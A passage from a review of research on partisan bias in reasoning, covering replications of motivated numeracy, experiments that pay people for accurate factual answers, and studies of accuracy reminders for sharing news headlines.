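*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) is harder to dismiss. They published their analysis plan in advance, repeated the original design with 3,000 people, and found no consistent tendency for numeracy to widen the gap.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer Kahan and Peters's objection directly. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that represents the American population, and one of the original researchers agreed that it was representative enough. In January 2022, each of the 2,355 participants read one table, with the original numbers, about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

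Participants showed partisan bias, as they were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But the same difference in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the answer was welcome and 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. More numerate people on both sides made fewer mistakes, while the gap between the sides stayed about the same.

On gun control, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half of participants and 2 points among the more numerate half, the opposite of what Kahan would expect. On taxes, the difference leaned in the direction he would expect. Neither difference was statistically significant, and some scatter is normal across five topics.

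The complaint about samples is a good objection to Ballarini and Sloman, and a reasonable one to Connor and colleagues, but it doesn't apply to Stagnaro and colleagues. A defender of Kahan's theory could still reasonably object that only about 470 people saw the gun control table, fewer than in the original experiment, or that guns may have divided Americans differently in 2013. But the theory concerns any fact that has become a sign of group loyalty, and Stagnaro and colleagues had checked beforehand that their topics sharply divided Democrats and Republicans. If the effect appears only with handguns, and only in some years, it can't explain much about why partisans disagree.

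### Party loyalty or prior belief

Someone who adds up a restaurant bill and gets an absurd total will add it up again. If the total looks about right, she pays without checking. She wants the correct figure both times, but she is more likely to catch a mistake when the total surprises her. Numerate partisans may treat the handgun table the same way, checking their first impression only when it conflicts with what they already believed. That would produce the original pattern even if they had no wish to protect their group. The same pattern should appear with subjects where no party has a view.

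Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reported something similar. They asked 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk what effect they expected gun control or the skin cream to have, then gave them the handgun or the skin cream problem. Numeracy did not widen the gap when people were grouped by political outlook. But when Yu and Opfer grouped them by what they had expected, numeracy helped more if the data confirmed the expectation, for skin cream as well as handguns. Political outlook was a poor guide to expectations, correlating at only 0.24 with beliefs about gun control.

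Yu and Opfer suggest that motivated numeracy may be a general overconfidence among people who are good with numbers. This suggestion calls for caution because they had not planned the analysis in advance and some of the figures are strange. On skin cream, participants were right 61% of the time when the data contradicted their expectations and only 37% of the time when the data confirmed them. On handguns, the figures were 52% and 50%. People who were protecting their beliefs should have done better with data that confirmed those beliefs. In two of the four versions, one of them about skin cream, the more numerate participants did worse than the less numerate, which is hard to explain under any theory.

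Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs. Their participants were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already thought. In this better sample, neither that advantage nor the partisan bias grew with numeracy. Controlling for prior beliefs reduced the partisan bias only from 9 points to 8. The remaining 8 points could reflect a directional goal, though a survey question about prior beliefs is unlikely to capture everything a person expects.

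### Slow thinking and self-control

Good reasoning involves more than numeracy. Psychologists also measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a quick answer before giving it. One question asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The intuitive answer is first, but the correct answer is second.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased*, compared reflective and less reflective people by a stricter standard than the table task allows. They asked participants how likely they thought politically charged claims were, gave them evidence that was informative but not conclusive, and asked again. This let them calculate how much each person should have changed their estimate under Bayes's rule, and whether those who changed it too little did so mainly when the evidence hurt their party.

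This standard lets each participant start from their own prior and tests what they end up believing, whereas the table task tests only whether people can say what a table shows. More reflective participants ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that reflection made their errors more partisan.

Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, found a weaker version of the same pattern in Britain. In their study, 504 people rated 4,963 news messages between them. They favoured messages that suited their views, whether or not the topic was political. On political topics, more reflective people were probably slightly less biased. The results for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were inconclusive.

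An earlier summary of the same research, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), put the finding more boldly, giving odds of 20 to 1 that reflection goes with less political bias rather than more. Those odds are about the direction of the relationship, which can be fairly certain even if the relationship is too small to matter much.

All these studies compare people who already differ in how they think. Reflective people may also be better educated or follow the news more closely, so it doesn't follow that teaching someone to reflect would make her less biased. The studies are still evidence against the idea that careful thinking mainly serves to defend one's party.

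### When the right answer is easy to see

Researchers have had more success changing how evidence is presented than changing how people reason about it. Yu and Opfer drew each row of the table as a line, with one colour for the share that improved and another for the share that got worse. All the lines were the same length, so participants could compare the proportions by eye. With the lines, 56% chose the right answer, compared with 43% with the table. The lines helped as much with skin cream as with handguns, and did not change the effect of prior attitudes.

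Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave their participants more help. They showed people in Britain an invented study of German towns that tested whether more generous rules on Muslim prayer rooms had raised or lowered support for Islamic extremism. They compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures authoritarian, conservative and traditional attitudes. Everyone tried the problem once without help and then saw it again with help.

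In the first experiment, with 974 people, the help was a written explanation showing all the sums and their results. Accuracy rose, but the bias fell only slightly. In the second, with 1,004 people, the researchers printed the percentages next to the counts in the table.

| Score on the scale | What the table showed about generous rules | Correct with counts only | Correct with percentages added |
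|---|---|---|---|
| High | More extremism (congenial) | 64% | 64% |
| High | Less extremism (uncongenial) | 31% | 62% |
| Low | Less extremism (congenial) | 66% | 87% |
| Low | More extremism (uncongenial) | 47% | 74% |

The bias fell from 33 points to 2 among high scorers, but only from 19 to 13 among low scorers. Each figure comes from about 40 people, and no group saw the problem twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

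Even so, the two experiments suggest that many people would not work through a paragraph of arithmetic to discover something unwelcome, but would report it once it was in front of them. Both experiments gave participants the percentages, but in the first they had to read such a paragraph to find them. If people had simply refused to accept uncongenial evidence, they would have done so even when the percentages were easy to see. They apparently cared about accuracy a little, which is perhaps all one can expect when a mistake has no consequences for them.

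### What is left of the claim

The partisan bias in reading tables has mostly been replicated, but not for every topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

The claim that numeracy makes this bias worse has not held up as a general rule. The most representative test found no such effect, and larger or better-designed studies that also found none now outweigh the studies that did. The evidence also doesn't support the hope that numeracy would remove the bias. In the American panel, numerate partisans judged unwelcome evidence correctly more often than other people did, but still less often than they judged welcome evidence correctly. Teaching statistics would probably make both parties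 more accurate without bringing them much closer together.

The evidence may still support a weaker claim, that people use their skill less when the subject is political. In the first experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues, highly numerate participants were right 89% of the time about skin cream and 68% of the time about prayer rooms. In the second, the figures were 85% and 75%. The least numerate did about equally well on both subjects. The original experiment showed a similar drop among the top tenth in numeracy, from 75% on skin cream to 57% on handguns. Some of the difference between the groups may be because the least numerate were already doing no better than guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A drop in accuracy on both political sides also does not show that the gap between them has widened.

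Kahan and colleagues point out that in surveys, the Americans who understand science best are the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. Motivated numeracy was also supposed to explain this division, and the failed replications don't cast doubt on the division itself. People who know more science probably also follow politics more closely, so they know better what their own side says about these subjects and have heard more of its arguments. That could explain why they are more divided, even if they are no worse at weighing evidence.

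## Answering factual questions: what changes when accuracy is paid

Surveys in which well-informed partisans disagree most record only what people say, and respondents lose nothing by answering wrongly. Researchers can change that by asking everyone the same factual questions and offering a random group money for right answers. They then check whether Democrats and Republicans in that group give more similar answers than those in the unpaid group. The offer contains no information about the topics of the questions, such as unemployment or the national debt, so if it narrows the gap, some people either knew better than they had been saying or could have given a less partisan answer with more care.

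Expressive responding, or cheerleading, means giving the party's answer despite knowing better. Some people who still give their party's answer when paid for accuracy have no belief about the matter, so the partisan gap that remains can't all be treated as sincere disagreement.

### What a payment can reveal

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues make this point in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2015). Their model is much like the voter's choice between being right and being loyal, except that people choose what to say, whatever they believe.

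Suppose a survey asks three Republicans whether unemployment rose or fell while Barack Obama was president. (It fell.) Each of them gets 1 point of satisfaction from giving a right answer and 2 points from giving the answer that makes Obama look bad. The first thinks there is a 20% chance that unemployment rose, the second 50% and the third 80%. The researchers then offer 10 points for a right answer, and later add an offer of 8 points for admitting "don't know". (The numbers are invented.)

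| Chance she gives to "it rose" | Answer without payment | Answer with 10 points for being right | Answer with 8 points for "don't know" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| 50% | Rose | Rose | Don't know |
| 80% | Rose | Rose | Rose |

Without payment, the first Republican gets 0.2 × 1 + 2 = 2.2 points from "rose" and only 0.8 from "fell", so she supports her party and says "rose". With payment, "rose" is worth 0.2 × 11 + 2 = 4.2 and "fell" is worth 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so she answers truthfully. The second has no idea, so both answers are equally likely to win the money and she may as well support her party, however large the prize for a right answer. But if she is offered 8 points for admitting ignorance, she accepts, because "rose" is worth only 0.5 × 11 + 2 = 7.5 to her. Only the third sincerely believes that unemployment rose, and she gives the same answer throughout.

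An ordinary poll would count all three as believing that unemployment rose. If they were paid for right answers, two would still say it rose, even though one of those two does not believe it.

### The first experiments

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in a YouGov internet survey in October 2008. They analysed the answers of 419 Democrats and Republicans to questions on topics such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. Participants had 20 seconds for each question. In the paid group, each right answer earned another entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, so a right answer was worth about 17 cents.

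The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was 55% smaller when people were paid for accuracy, falling from 11.8% to 5.3% of a scale that runs from the most Republican answer to the most Democratic one. These figures cover only the eight questions on which the unpaid group had shown a clear gap. Choosing questions this way probably exaggerates the fall a little, since some of those gaps will have been large by chance.

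The payment also weakened the link between people's factual answers and their support for Obama. In the unpaid group, people whose answers were one standard deviation more Democratic were 22 points more likely to back him, compared with 13 points in the paid group. Some people in the unpaid group were apparently using their answers to express whom they supported.

In the second experiment, in 2012, Bullock and colleagues had 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk answer questions by moving a slider along a scale. Right answers earned between 10 cents and $1. A third group could also choose "don't know", which paid between a fifth and a third as much as a right answer.

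| Group | Distance between the parties, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Flat fee | 14.5% |
| Money for right answers | 5.8% |
| Money for right answers, and less for "don't know" | 2.8% |

Nearly half of the answers in the third group were "don't know". *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research by Bullock and Lenz (2019), reports that people chose that option only 15% of the time when it earned nothing. The slider covered a fifth of the scale, so anyone offered a fifth of the full payment for "don't know" would have earned more on average by guessing if she could rule out even a fifth of the scale. Many people took the smaller payment anyway. They may have liked its certainty, but they can't have had much confidence in their party's answer.

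The final fall from 5.8% to 2.8% is partly due to how Bullock and colleagues scored "don't know" answers. They gave each one the same position on the scale, whichever party the respondent supported. If about half of each party answers "don't know", the gap falls by about half even when everyone else disagrees as much as before. So the extra payment probably revealed how many people had no real belief to report, without bringing the others closer together.

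*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) used two nationally representative samples and found that asking people to be accurate might change their answers even without payment. In 2004, 618 people answered five questions about the economy, such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt, and some earned $1 for each right answer. In 2008, with 1,511 people, the payment was $2. Another group got no money but read that it was "really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can".

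The measure of bias was the share of answers that were wrong in favour of the person's own party, minus the share that were wrong in favour of the other party. Across the two samples, payment cut this bias from 11.5 percentage points to 6.1. In 2008, the appeal reduced it as much as payment did.

| Group in 2008 | Wrong, suits own party | Right | Wrong, suits other party | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
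| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |
| $2 for each right answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |

(Rounding accounts for small discrepancies.)

The appeal hardly changed the number of right answers. People who didn't know the unemployment rate still didn't know it, but their errors favoured their party less. This looks more like a change in how people guess than a sign that they had been hiding what they knew. With only about 200 people in each group, though, the true effect of either treatment could be several points larger or close to zero. Bullock and Lenz also note that similar appeals had no clear effect in three other experiments.

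Prior and colleagues found that people who knew more about politics in general gave more biased answers about the economy, but only when they had no incentive to be accurate. The best-informed partisans are often the most divided, and this result suggests that some of the extra division may arise only when they answer the question.

### Two photographs of a crowd

Paying people for correct answers could make them more honest or make them think harder. To isolate the effect on honesty, researchers need a question that takes no thought. Schaffner and Luks (2018) asked about the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, which Trump wrongly claimed was bigger than Obama's. They showed people a photograph of each crowd and asked which contained more people.

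Bullock and Lenz report that 15% of Trump voters chose the obviously smaller crowd as the larger one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. The answer was in front of participants, so they didn't have to trust statistics or remember anything. A few Trump voters may have clicked carelessly, as some Clinton voters presumably did, but the other wrong answers are hard to explain except as expressions of support for Trump.

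The result shows that cheerleading happens, but also that most Trump voters would not say something plainly false to defend him, at least in this case. Schaffner and Luks think that more would have done so if they had recognised the photographs and known about the dispute. Ross and Levy (2023) repeated the test with photographs of the same two crowds, so we can infer little from it about other subjects, especially since few political questions have an answer that anyone can see at a glance.

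### Paying people after they have seen the evidence

Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, applied the payment method to Kahan's handgun table. They wanted to know whether participants who gave the wrong answer had misread the table, as Kahan thought, or had read it correctly and refused to report what it showed. They removed the table from the screen before offering some participants 10 cents for the right answer, so the offer could not make anyone study the numbers more carefully.

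The main analysis covers 1,290 people from Mechanical Turk who had done well on a short numeracy test, grouped by whether they supported the right to carry concealed handguns.

| Participants | Result of the study | Correct without payment | Correct with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of concealed carry | Congenial | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Opponents of concealed carry | Uncongenial | 41.0% | 57.0% |
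| Supporters of concealed carry | Congenial | 54.6% | 54.0% |
| Supporters of concealed carry | Uncongenial | 42.6% | 40.1% |

A 10-cent payment eliminated a bias of more than 14 points among opponents but had no effect among supporters. A later sample of about 1,000 people showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference between the groups. Khanna and Sood suggest that supporters may feel more strongly about guns, but they did not test this. With an easier table about the minimum wage, payment reduced the bias among opponents of an increase from 27 points to 16, though this drop could be due to chance. Supporters of an increase were better at reporting the unwelcome result, whether or not they were paid, which fits neither explanation.

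Khanna and Sood also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how convincing and well done the handgun study was. A congenial result raised the rating by 0.08 points in the unpaid group and by 0.42 points in the paid group. They conclude that bias has a "whack-a-mole nature", meaning that people who admit what an unwelcome study found then judge the study more harshly.

This would be an important qualification to every experiment that pays for answers, because participants could give the right answer without accepting it. But the evidence is weak, because the two effects differ by only a third of a point on an 11-point scale, and given the uncertainty around each, chance could easily have produced that difference. A lower rating for a surprising study can also be honest, as it was for Anna and Ben.

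### True news from the other side

Between November 2020 and May 2022, psychologists ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans, using news headlines in place of economic statistics. Participants judged the accuracy of 16 headlines, half of them false. In an earlier test, half of the headlines had been more believable to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants could earn $1 for judging at least 15 headlines correctly, or 50 cents for 13.

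In the first experiment, with 462 people, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. This was an increase in truth discernment, the gap between people's belief in true items and their belief in false ones. Payment also reduced partisan bias by 31%, measured as the number of congenial headlines a person accepted minus the number of uncongenial ones.

Almost all of the improvement came from true headlines that suited the other party. Participants accepted 38% of these without payment and 52% with it. Belief in false headlines hardly changed, either here or when the researchers combined all four experiments. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to reduce belief in fake news.

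The second experiment, with 998 people, tested the two goals against each other. One group could earn money for correctly judging whether headlines were accurate. Another could earn it for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like if participants shared them on social media, a reward similar to collecting likes. A third group could earn both rewards, and a fourth could earn neither. All four groups judged the headlines' accuracy.

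| What participants could earn money for | True headlines accepted minus false headlines accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 |
| Accuracy | 3.01 |
| Predicting what their party would like | 1.78 |
| Both | 2.42 |

People who could earn money both for accuracy and for judging what their political side would like were worse at telling true from false than those paid only for accuracy. Having to think about what their side would like seems to have reduced the benefit of paying for accuracy. The social reward alone lowered discernment slightly compared with no payment, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it didn't increase partisan bias in judgements of accuracy. The experiment supports the idea that social goals can interfere with accuracy, but not the stronger claim that people start believing whatever would please their friends.

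In the third experiment, 921 people matched to the national population on age, sex, ethnicity and party also became more accurate and less biased when they could earn money. The researchers hid the source of the headlines from half of them to check whether participants were rejecting headlines because they disliked the outlet. The effects looked somewhat smaller without the source, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

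The fourth experiment, with 983 people, added an unpaid group who read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false news damages a person's reputation. They also expected to find out their score at the end. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% in the untreated group and 49% in the paid group. The text did not clearly improve their overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones or reduce their partisan bias.

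The researchers conclude that much of the partisan divide over news comes from a lack of motivation to be accurate. The experiments support this for some of the divide, but about 70% of it remained when participants were paid for accuracy.

### Unfamiliar claims and higher stakes

The remaining 70% might shrink if the stakes were higher, or it might consist of sincere beliefs, which money cannot correct. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tried to find out using claims that people would not have seen before. They argue that many people have already heard the truth about a familiar claim and need only a reason to admit it. To judge a new claim, people must rely on their general view of the world, which differs between liberals and conservatives.

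Stein and colleagues took 20 findings from academic journals, each of which suited either liberals or conservatives, and summarised each in a tweet-length statement. They reversed half of the statements to make them false. In three experiments, 1,344 liberals and conservatives accepted or rejected each statement.

In the first experiment, participants gained 10 cents for each right decision and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These incentives reduced partisan bias by about a third. The second experiment raised both amounts to $1.50.

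| Statement | Accepted as true, flat fee | Accepted as true, $1.50 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| True and congenial | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| True and uncongenial | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| False and congenial | 51.2% | 44.8% |
| False and uncongenial | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Here bias fell by only 22%. The two experiments recruited participants through different websites, so this doesn't mean a larger payment works less well than a small one, but the larger payment clearly did not work 15 times better. The remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20, or 57% of the bonus they could have earned. These participants did online tasks for a few dollars, and it is hard to believe they gave up so much just to cheer for their side.

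They might still have been unsure and used their politics to break ties, like the Republican who gave even odds on unemployment. The third experiment dealt with this by ensuring that people who rejected a statement neither gained nor lost money. In one version, accepting a true statement earned $1.50 and accepting a false one cost 50 cents, so it paid to accept anything that seemed more than 25% likely to be true. In another version, the amounts were reversed, so it paid to accept only statements that seemed more than 75% likely to be true.

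If partisans had only been breaking ties, most of the bias should have disappeared in the second version. It fell by 39% for true statements and 44% for false ones, more than in the first version (27% and 36%), but over half remained. Some participants may not have worked out the odds. Even so, many people seem to have been fairly confident about claims they were reading for the first time.

### How much of the gap the money closes

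Payment removed between a fifth and a third of the partisan difference in both the headline experiments and Stein and colleagues' experiments. Their conclusions seem opposed because one team emphasises the part that disappeared and the other the part that survived. The earliest studies had noticeably different results.

| Experiment | Subject | Fall in the partisan gap or bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | The economy and the wars | 55% |
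| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | Mostly political statistics | 60% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 and 2008 | The economy | 47% |
| First two headline experiments | News headlines | 31% and 27% |
| Stein and colleagues, 10 cents at stake | Unfamiliar research findings | 34% |
| Stein and colleagues, $1.50 at stake | Unfamiliar research findings | 22% |

The type of question probably explains some of the contrast. Few people have any firm belief about the exact size of the federal debt, so they can easily give up a partisan guess. They have more to agree or disagree with in a headline or a claim about society. A recent analysis of 44 American studies that used payments and other methods to reduce expressive responding suggests that the lower figures are more typical. The average gap between the parties fell from 19% of the scale to 14%, or by about a quarter.

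Rewarding people for rejecting a rumour sometimes hardly changes how many endorse it. Bullock and Lenz describe an experiment by Adam Berinsky (2018) in which some people could finish a survey five minutes early by saying that Obama was not a Muslim. Among Republicans, 42% still said that he was, compared with 44% of those who did not get the offer. Berinsky also used a more anonymous method, asking people only how many statements on a list they believed, not which ones. This put the figure at 37%. Both results suggest that most Republicans who repeated the rumour believed it.

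Peterson and Iyengar (2021) also concluded that most factual disagreement is sincere. They let participants choose which news to read during the study, and 855 people also let them track their web browsing. The political slant of the news people chose in the study matched that of the news they read in everyday life, according to PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020). People who were only pretending for the researchers would have had little reason to read news with the same slant at home. But a directional goal may still have influenced sincere beliefs, if people chose congenial news because they wanted to hear good things about their side.

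### Other effects of a payment

All these percentages depend on the assumption that money changes only how much people want to be right. It might also lead them to look up the answers, and then a narrower gap would not be evidence of what they had believed. Time limits make looking up answers difficult. Bullock and colleagues also included obscure questions, such as when Bangladesh became independent, and the paid group did no better on them than the unpaid group. Some later researchers have paid for correct predictions of future events, which nobody can look up.

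Participants might also give the answer they expect the researchers to want. This is a particular problem in the headline experiments, where people knew fact-checkers would decide what was correct. A Republican could accept a headline from a newspaper she distrusts because she expects fact-checkers to trust it. Few participants admitted to answering against their beliefs, and the unpaid text about accuracy had a similar but smaller effect. But that text also promised people a score, so it may have encouraged some of the same guessing.

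Bullock and Lenz offer better evidence on this point. If people assume that researchers are liberal, payment should narrow the gap most when the right answer suits Democrats. But in Bullock and colleagues' experiments, payment narrowed the gap by 12 points when the right answer suited Republicans and by 7 when it suited Democrats. If participants in Stein and colleagues' experiments did try to guess what social scientists believe, that would have brought liberals' and conservatives' answers closer together, so their real disagreement would be larger than it appears.

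Effort is much harder to separate from honesty. Bullock and Lenz call it congenial inference when people work out an answer on the spot in a way that favours their party. Asked about unemployment under a Democratic president, a Republican might remember a local factory that closed and stop there. If a right answer earned money, she might go on to remember that her sister had just found a job. Her first answer was sincere, but it came from the one-sided memory search that Kunda describes. Payment would narrow the partisan gap in her case too, so her answers alone wouldn't show whether she had been cheerleading.

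People who change their answers when paid to be accurate may have wanted the truth from the start. Someone who knows nothing about inflation under Ronald Reagan, except that he was a Republican, may sincerely think that her opinion of Republicans is the best clue available. Payment could make her doubt that clue and change her answer, and an experimenter would wrongly count the change as evidence of a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

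These explanations have different implications for how much people value accuracy. A cheerleader may hold accurate beliefs and care less about accuracy only in what she says. Congenial inference affects the belief itself, and people presumably do it when they read the news or argue with friends as well as when they answer surveys.

Researchers have tried to isolate insincere answers without offering money. One method is to let people state their opinion first. Americans often classify opinions they agree with as facts, but Graham and Yair (2025) found that they did so less often when they could first say whether they agreed. The chance to do so gives people no new reason to think harder, so the drop suggests that some answers were insincere. However, the extra question may also make it clearer what the researchers are asking.

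The analysis of 44 studies found that expressive responding was no more common among strong partisans or educated people than among others. This is awkward for both explanations. Strong partisans should have more reason to cheer, and their loyalty should also bias their memory more. Educated people should be better at both, because they know more about which answers help their side. Given this result, Prior and colleagues' finding about political knowledge may not extend beyond the questions they asked, and researchers do not yet have a good account of who gives these answers or why.

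### When the answer has consequences

Outside surveys, some partisans accept much larger losses than a missed bonus. Bullock and Lenz cite Wintoki and Xi (2017), who found that mutual-fund managers invested disproportionately in companies run by people who shared their politics, which lowered their returns and made their funds more volatile. The managers may simply have liked dealing with people on their own side. But if they thought those companies were better investments, they had a strong financial incentive to find out that they were wrong.

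Most citizens, like the voter who had to judge the tax cut, have much less at stake. Robbett and Matthews (2018) recreated her situation by having groups vote on the answers to factual questions. Everyone in a group earned a reward if the group chose correctly, but only some participants had a deciding vote. Bullock and Lenz report that the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 60% smaller when a participant's vote was decisive.

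The reward for a correct group decision was the same whether or not a participant's vote was decisive. National elections resemble the version in which the vote was not decisive, so the unpaid answers may be a better guide than the paid ones to how partisans use facts when they vote.

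## Sharing news: indifference to accuracy or inattention to it

Most people face about as few consequences for sharing a false story as for casting an ill-informed vote, and they can share it without believing it. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed 36 political headlines to about 1,000 Americans who said they would consider sharing political content. Half of the headlines were false. Half favoured Democrats and the other half favoured Republicans. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, while others said whether they would consider sharing it.

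| Difference between headlines | Rated accurate | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| True minus false | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Congenial minus uncongenial | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

Participants were much more likely to believe true headlines than false ones, but their willingness to share a headline depended more on whether it favoured their party than on whether it was true. They rated 18.2% of false headlines that favoured their party as accurate, but would consider sharing 37.4% of them. One false headline claimed that over 500 "migrant caravaners" had been arrested with suicide vests. 15.7% of Republicans thought it was accurate, but 51.1% would consider sharing it.

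The wording of the questions probably explains part of this contrast. The accuracy question began "To the best of your knowledge", while the sharing question asked only what people would consider doing. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, found that people distinguished true claims from false ones better when the sharing question included this phrase. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Pennycook and colleagues cite an analysis of real Twitter posts in which party also predicted sharing much better than truth did.

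### Three reasons to share a false story

People who share a false story may believe it. Pennycook and colleagues call this confusion and count motivated reasoning among its possible causes. Other people may know that the story is false but care more about supporting their side. Pennycook and colleagues think the most important explanation is that people value accuracy more than party, but that social media draws their attention to other things, such as pleasing their followers.

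When asked how important it was to share only accurate news, participants most often chose "extremely important". In a separate sample of 401 Americans, people rated accuracy as more important than whether a story was funny, interesting, surprising or in line with their politics. But people can say in a survey that they value accuracy even if they don't.

The inattention account adds one step to the choice between being right and being loyal. A person weighs only the considerations that she has in mind, so she can value accuracy highly and still ignore it. Suppose three people see the same story, and sharing it would please each one's friends by an amount worth 4 units to her. Each also has a cost of sharing something false, which she multiplies by the chance that the story is false. (The numbers are invented.)

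| Person | Chance she would give that the story is false | Cost of sharing a falsehood | Value of sharing if she thinks only of her friends | Value of sharing if she also thinks of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 80% | 10 | 4 | 4 − 8 = −4 |
| Loyal | 80% | 2 | 4 | 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 |
| Confused | 10% | 10 | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

All three share the story if they think only of their friends. A reminder about accuracy stops only the inattentive person, so researchers can test for inattention by reminding people and seeing whether they share less. But the test can miss inattention if the social reward is large. If sharing the story were worth 9 units to the inattentive person, she would share it even with accuracy in mind.

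### Reminding people about accuracy

Pennycook and colleagues tested a subtle reminder about accuracy. Before deciding which of 24 headlines they would share, some participants judged the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly for a different study. In two experiments, with 727 and 780 people, this made them less willing to share false headlines but no less willing to share true ones. The gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines, called sharing discernment, was 2.0 times as large as the control group's in one experiment and 2.4 times as large in the other.

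A third experiment, with 1,268 people, repeated the result in a sample closer to the American population. Participants who rated how funny a headline was did not become more discerning, so the effect came from thinking about accuracy and not from the extra task. In all three experiments, the reminder reduced sharing most for the least believable headlines. In the first two, participants who had received it did not rate accuracy as any more important afterwards. This is what we would expect if the reminder changed what they were thinking about without changing their values.

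To estimate how much each explanation contributes, the researchers recruited another 710 people. Some rated the accuracy of each headline just before deciding whether to share it, while others only decided whether to share. Comparing the two groups, the researchers attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, because that portion disappeared when people had to consider accuracy. Another 33% came from people who thought the headlines were true, and 16% from people who would share headlines they had rated as false.

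The 16% may be too low. Someone who has just told a researcher that a story is false may be embarrassed to say she would share it, even if she would do so in private, and the method would then count her as inattentive. The 33% could also include people who believed a story because it suited their side, so these figures don't show that only a sixth of the sharing had a political motive.

Pennycook and colleagues also tested an accuracy reminder on Twitter. They chose 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers consider highly untrustworthy, and sent them a private message asking about the accuracy of a non-political headline. They randomised the date of the message so that they could compare users who had just received it with users who had not yet received it.

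Fact-checkers' trust scores for news sites ranged from 0.02 for Infowars to 0.93 for the New York Times, with Breitbart at 0.16 and Fox News at 0.39. The sites these users shared had an average score of 0.34 before the message, and the average rose by 0.007, or 2.1%, in the following 24 hours. When the researchers left out days on which a user would not have posted anyway, the estimated rise was 4.8%. This is a real change in behaviour, but too small to make these users' feeds look much different.

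Only plain retweets improved, not posts in which users wrote something themselves. Pennycook and colleagues expected this, because people presumably think less before retweeting. The result also suggests that inattention explains only some sharing of dubious stories, since people who take the time to write about one may believe it or not mind that it is false.

### Weaker results in later studies

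A small change in sharing can double discernment, because the gap between the shares of true and false headlines that people pass on is small to begin with. Suppose people would share 34% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. If a reminder cuts their sharing of false headlines by only a tenth, to 27%, the gap grows from 4 points to 7, an increase of 75%.

Pennycook and Rand's *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) reports that reminders about accuracy improved discernment by an average of 72%. Their *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022) pooled 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that reminders reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10%. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, a study of over 34,000 people, found a similar reduction of 9.4%.

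Other teams have had less success. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues reported that a reminder nearly tripled discernment about COVID-19 headlines. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated that experiment with 701 people and found no significant effect. After adding another 882 people, as their plan required, they found a significant effect, but discernment was only 1.4 times as high with the reminder as without it. Their statistical test also did not correct for looking at the data twice. An exploratory analysis suggested that the reminder worked mainly on the first few headlines.

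Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, tested a reminder in an experiment with 4,900 people from Mechanical Turk. The reminder lowered willingness to share false posts by 0.06 points on a six-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. An unrelated news article lowered it by 0.12. A blunt message telling people to call out fake news lowered it by 0.20, but also made them less willing to share a true post. The experiment used only three false posts. People who got no message rated their willingness to share them at 4 out of 6 on average, so perhaps many participants were clicking through without much thought.

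Even a reliable effect would be imperfect evidence for inattention. *Combating misinformation*, a study of 33,233 Americans, compared nine ways of improving people's judgements about headlines. Many worked, although they relied on different psychological mechanisms. Participants might also take a reminder as a hint that the researchers want them to be careful, and respond to it in a survey without changing what they post at home.

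### Republicans, Democrats and committed partisans

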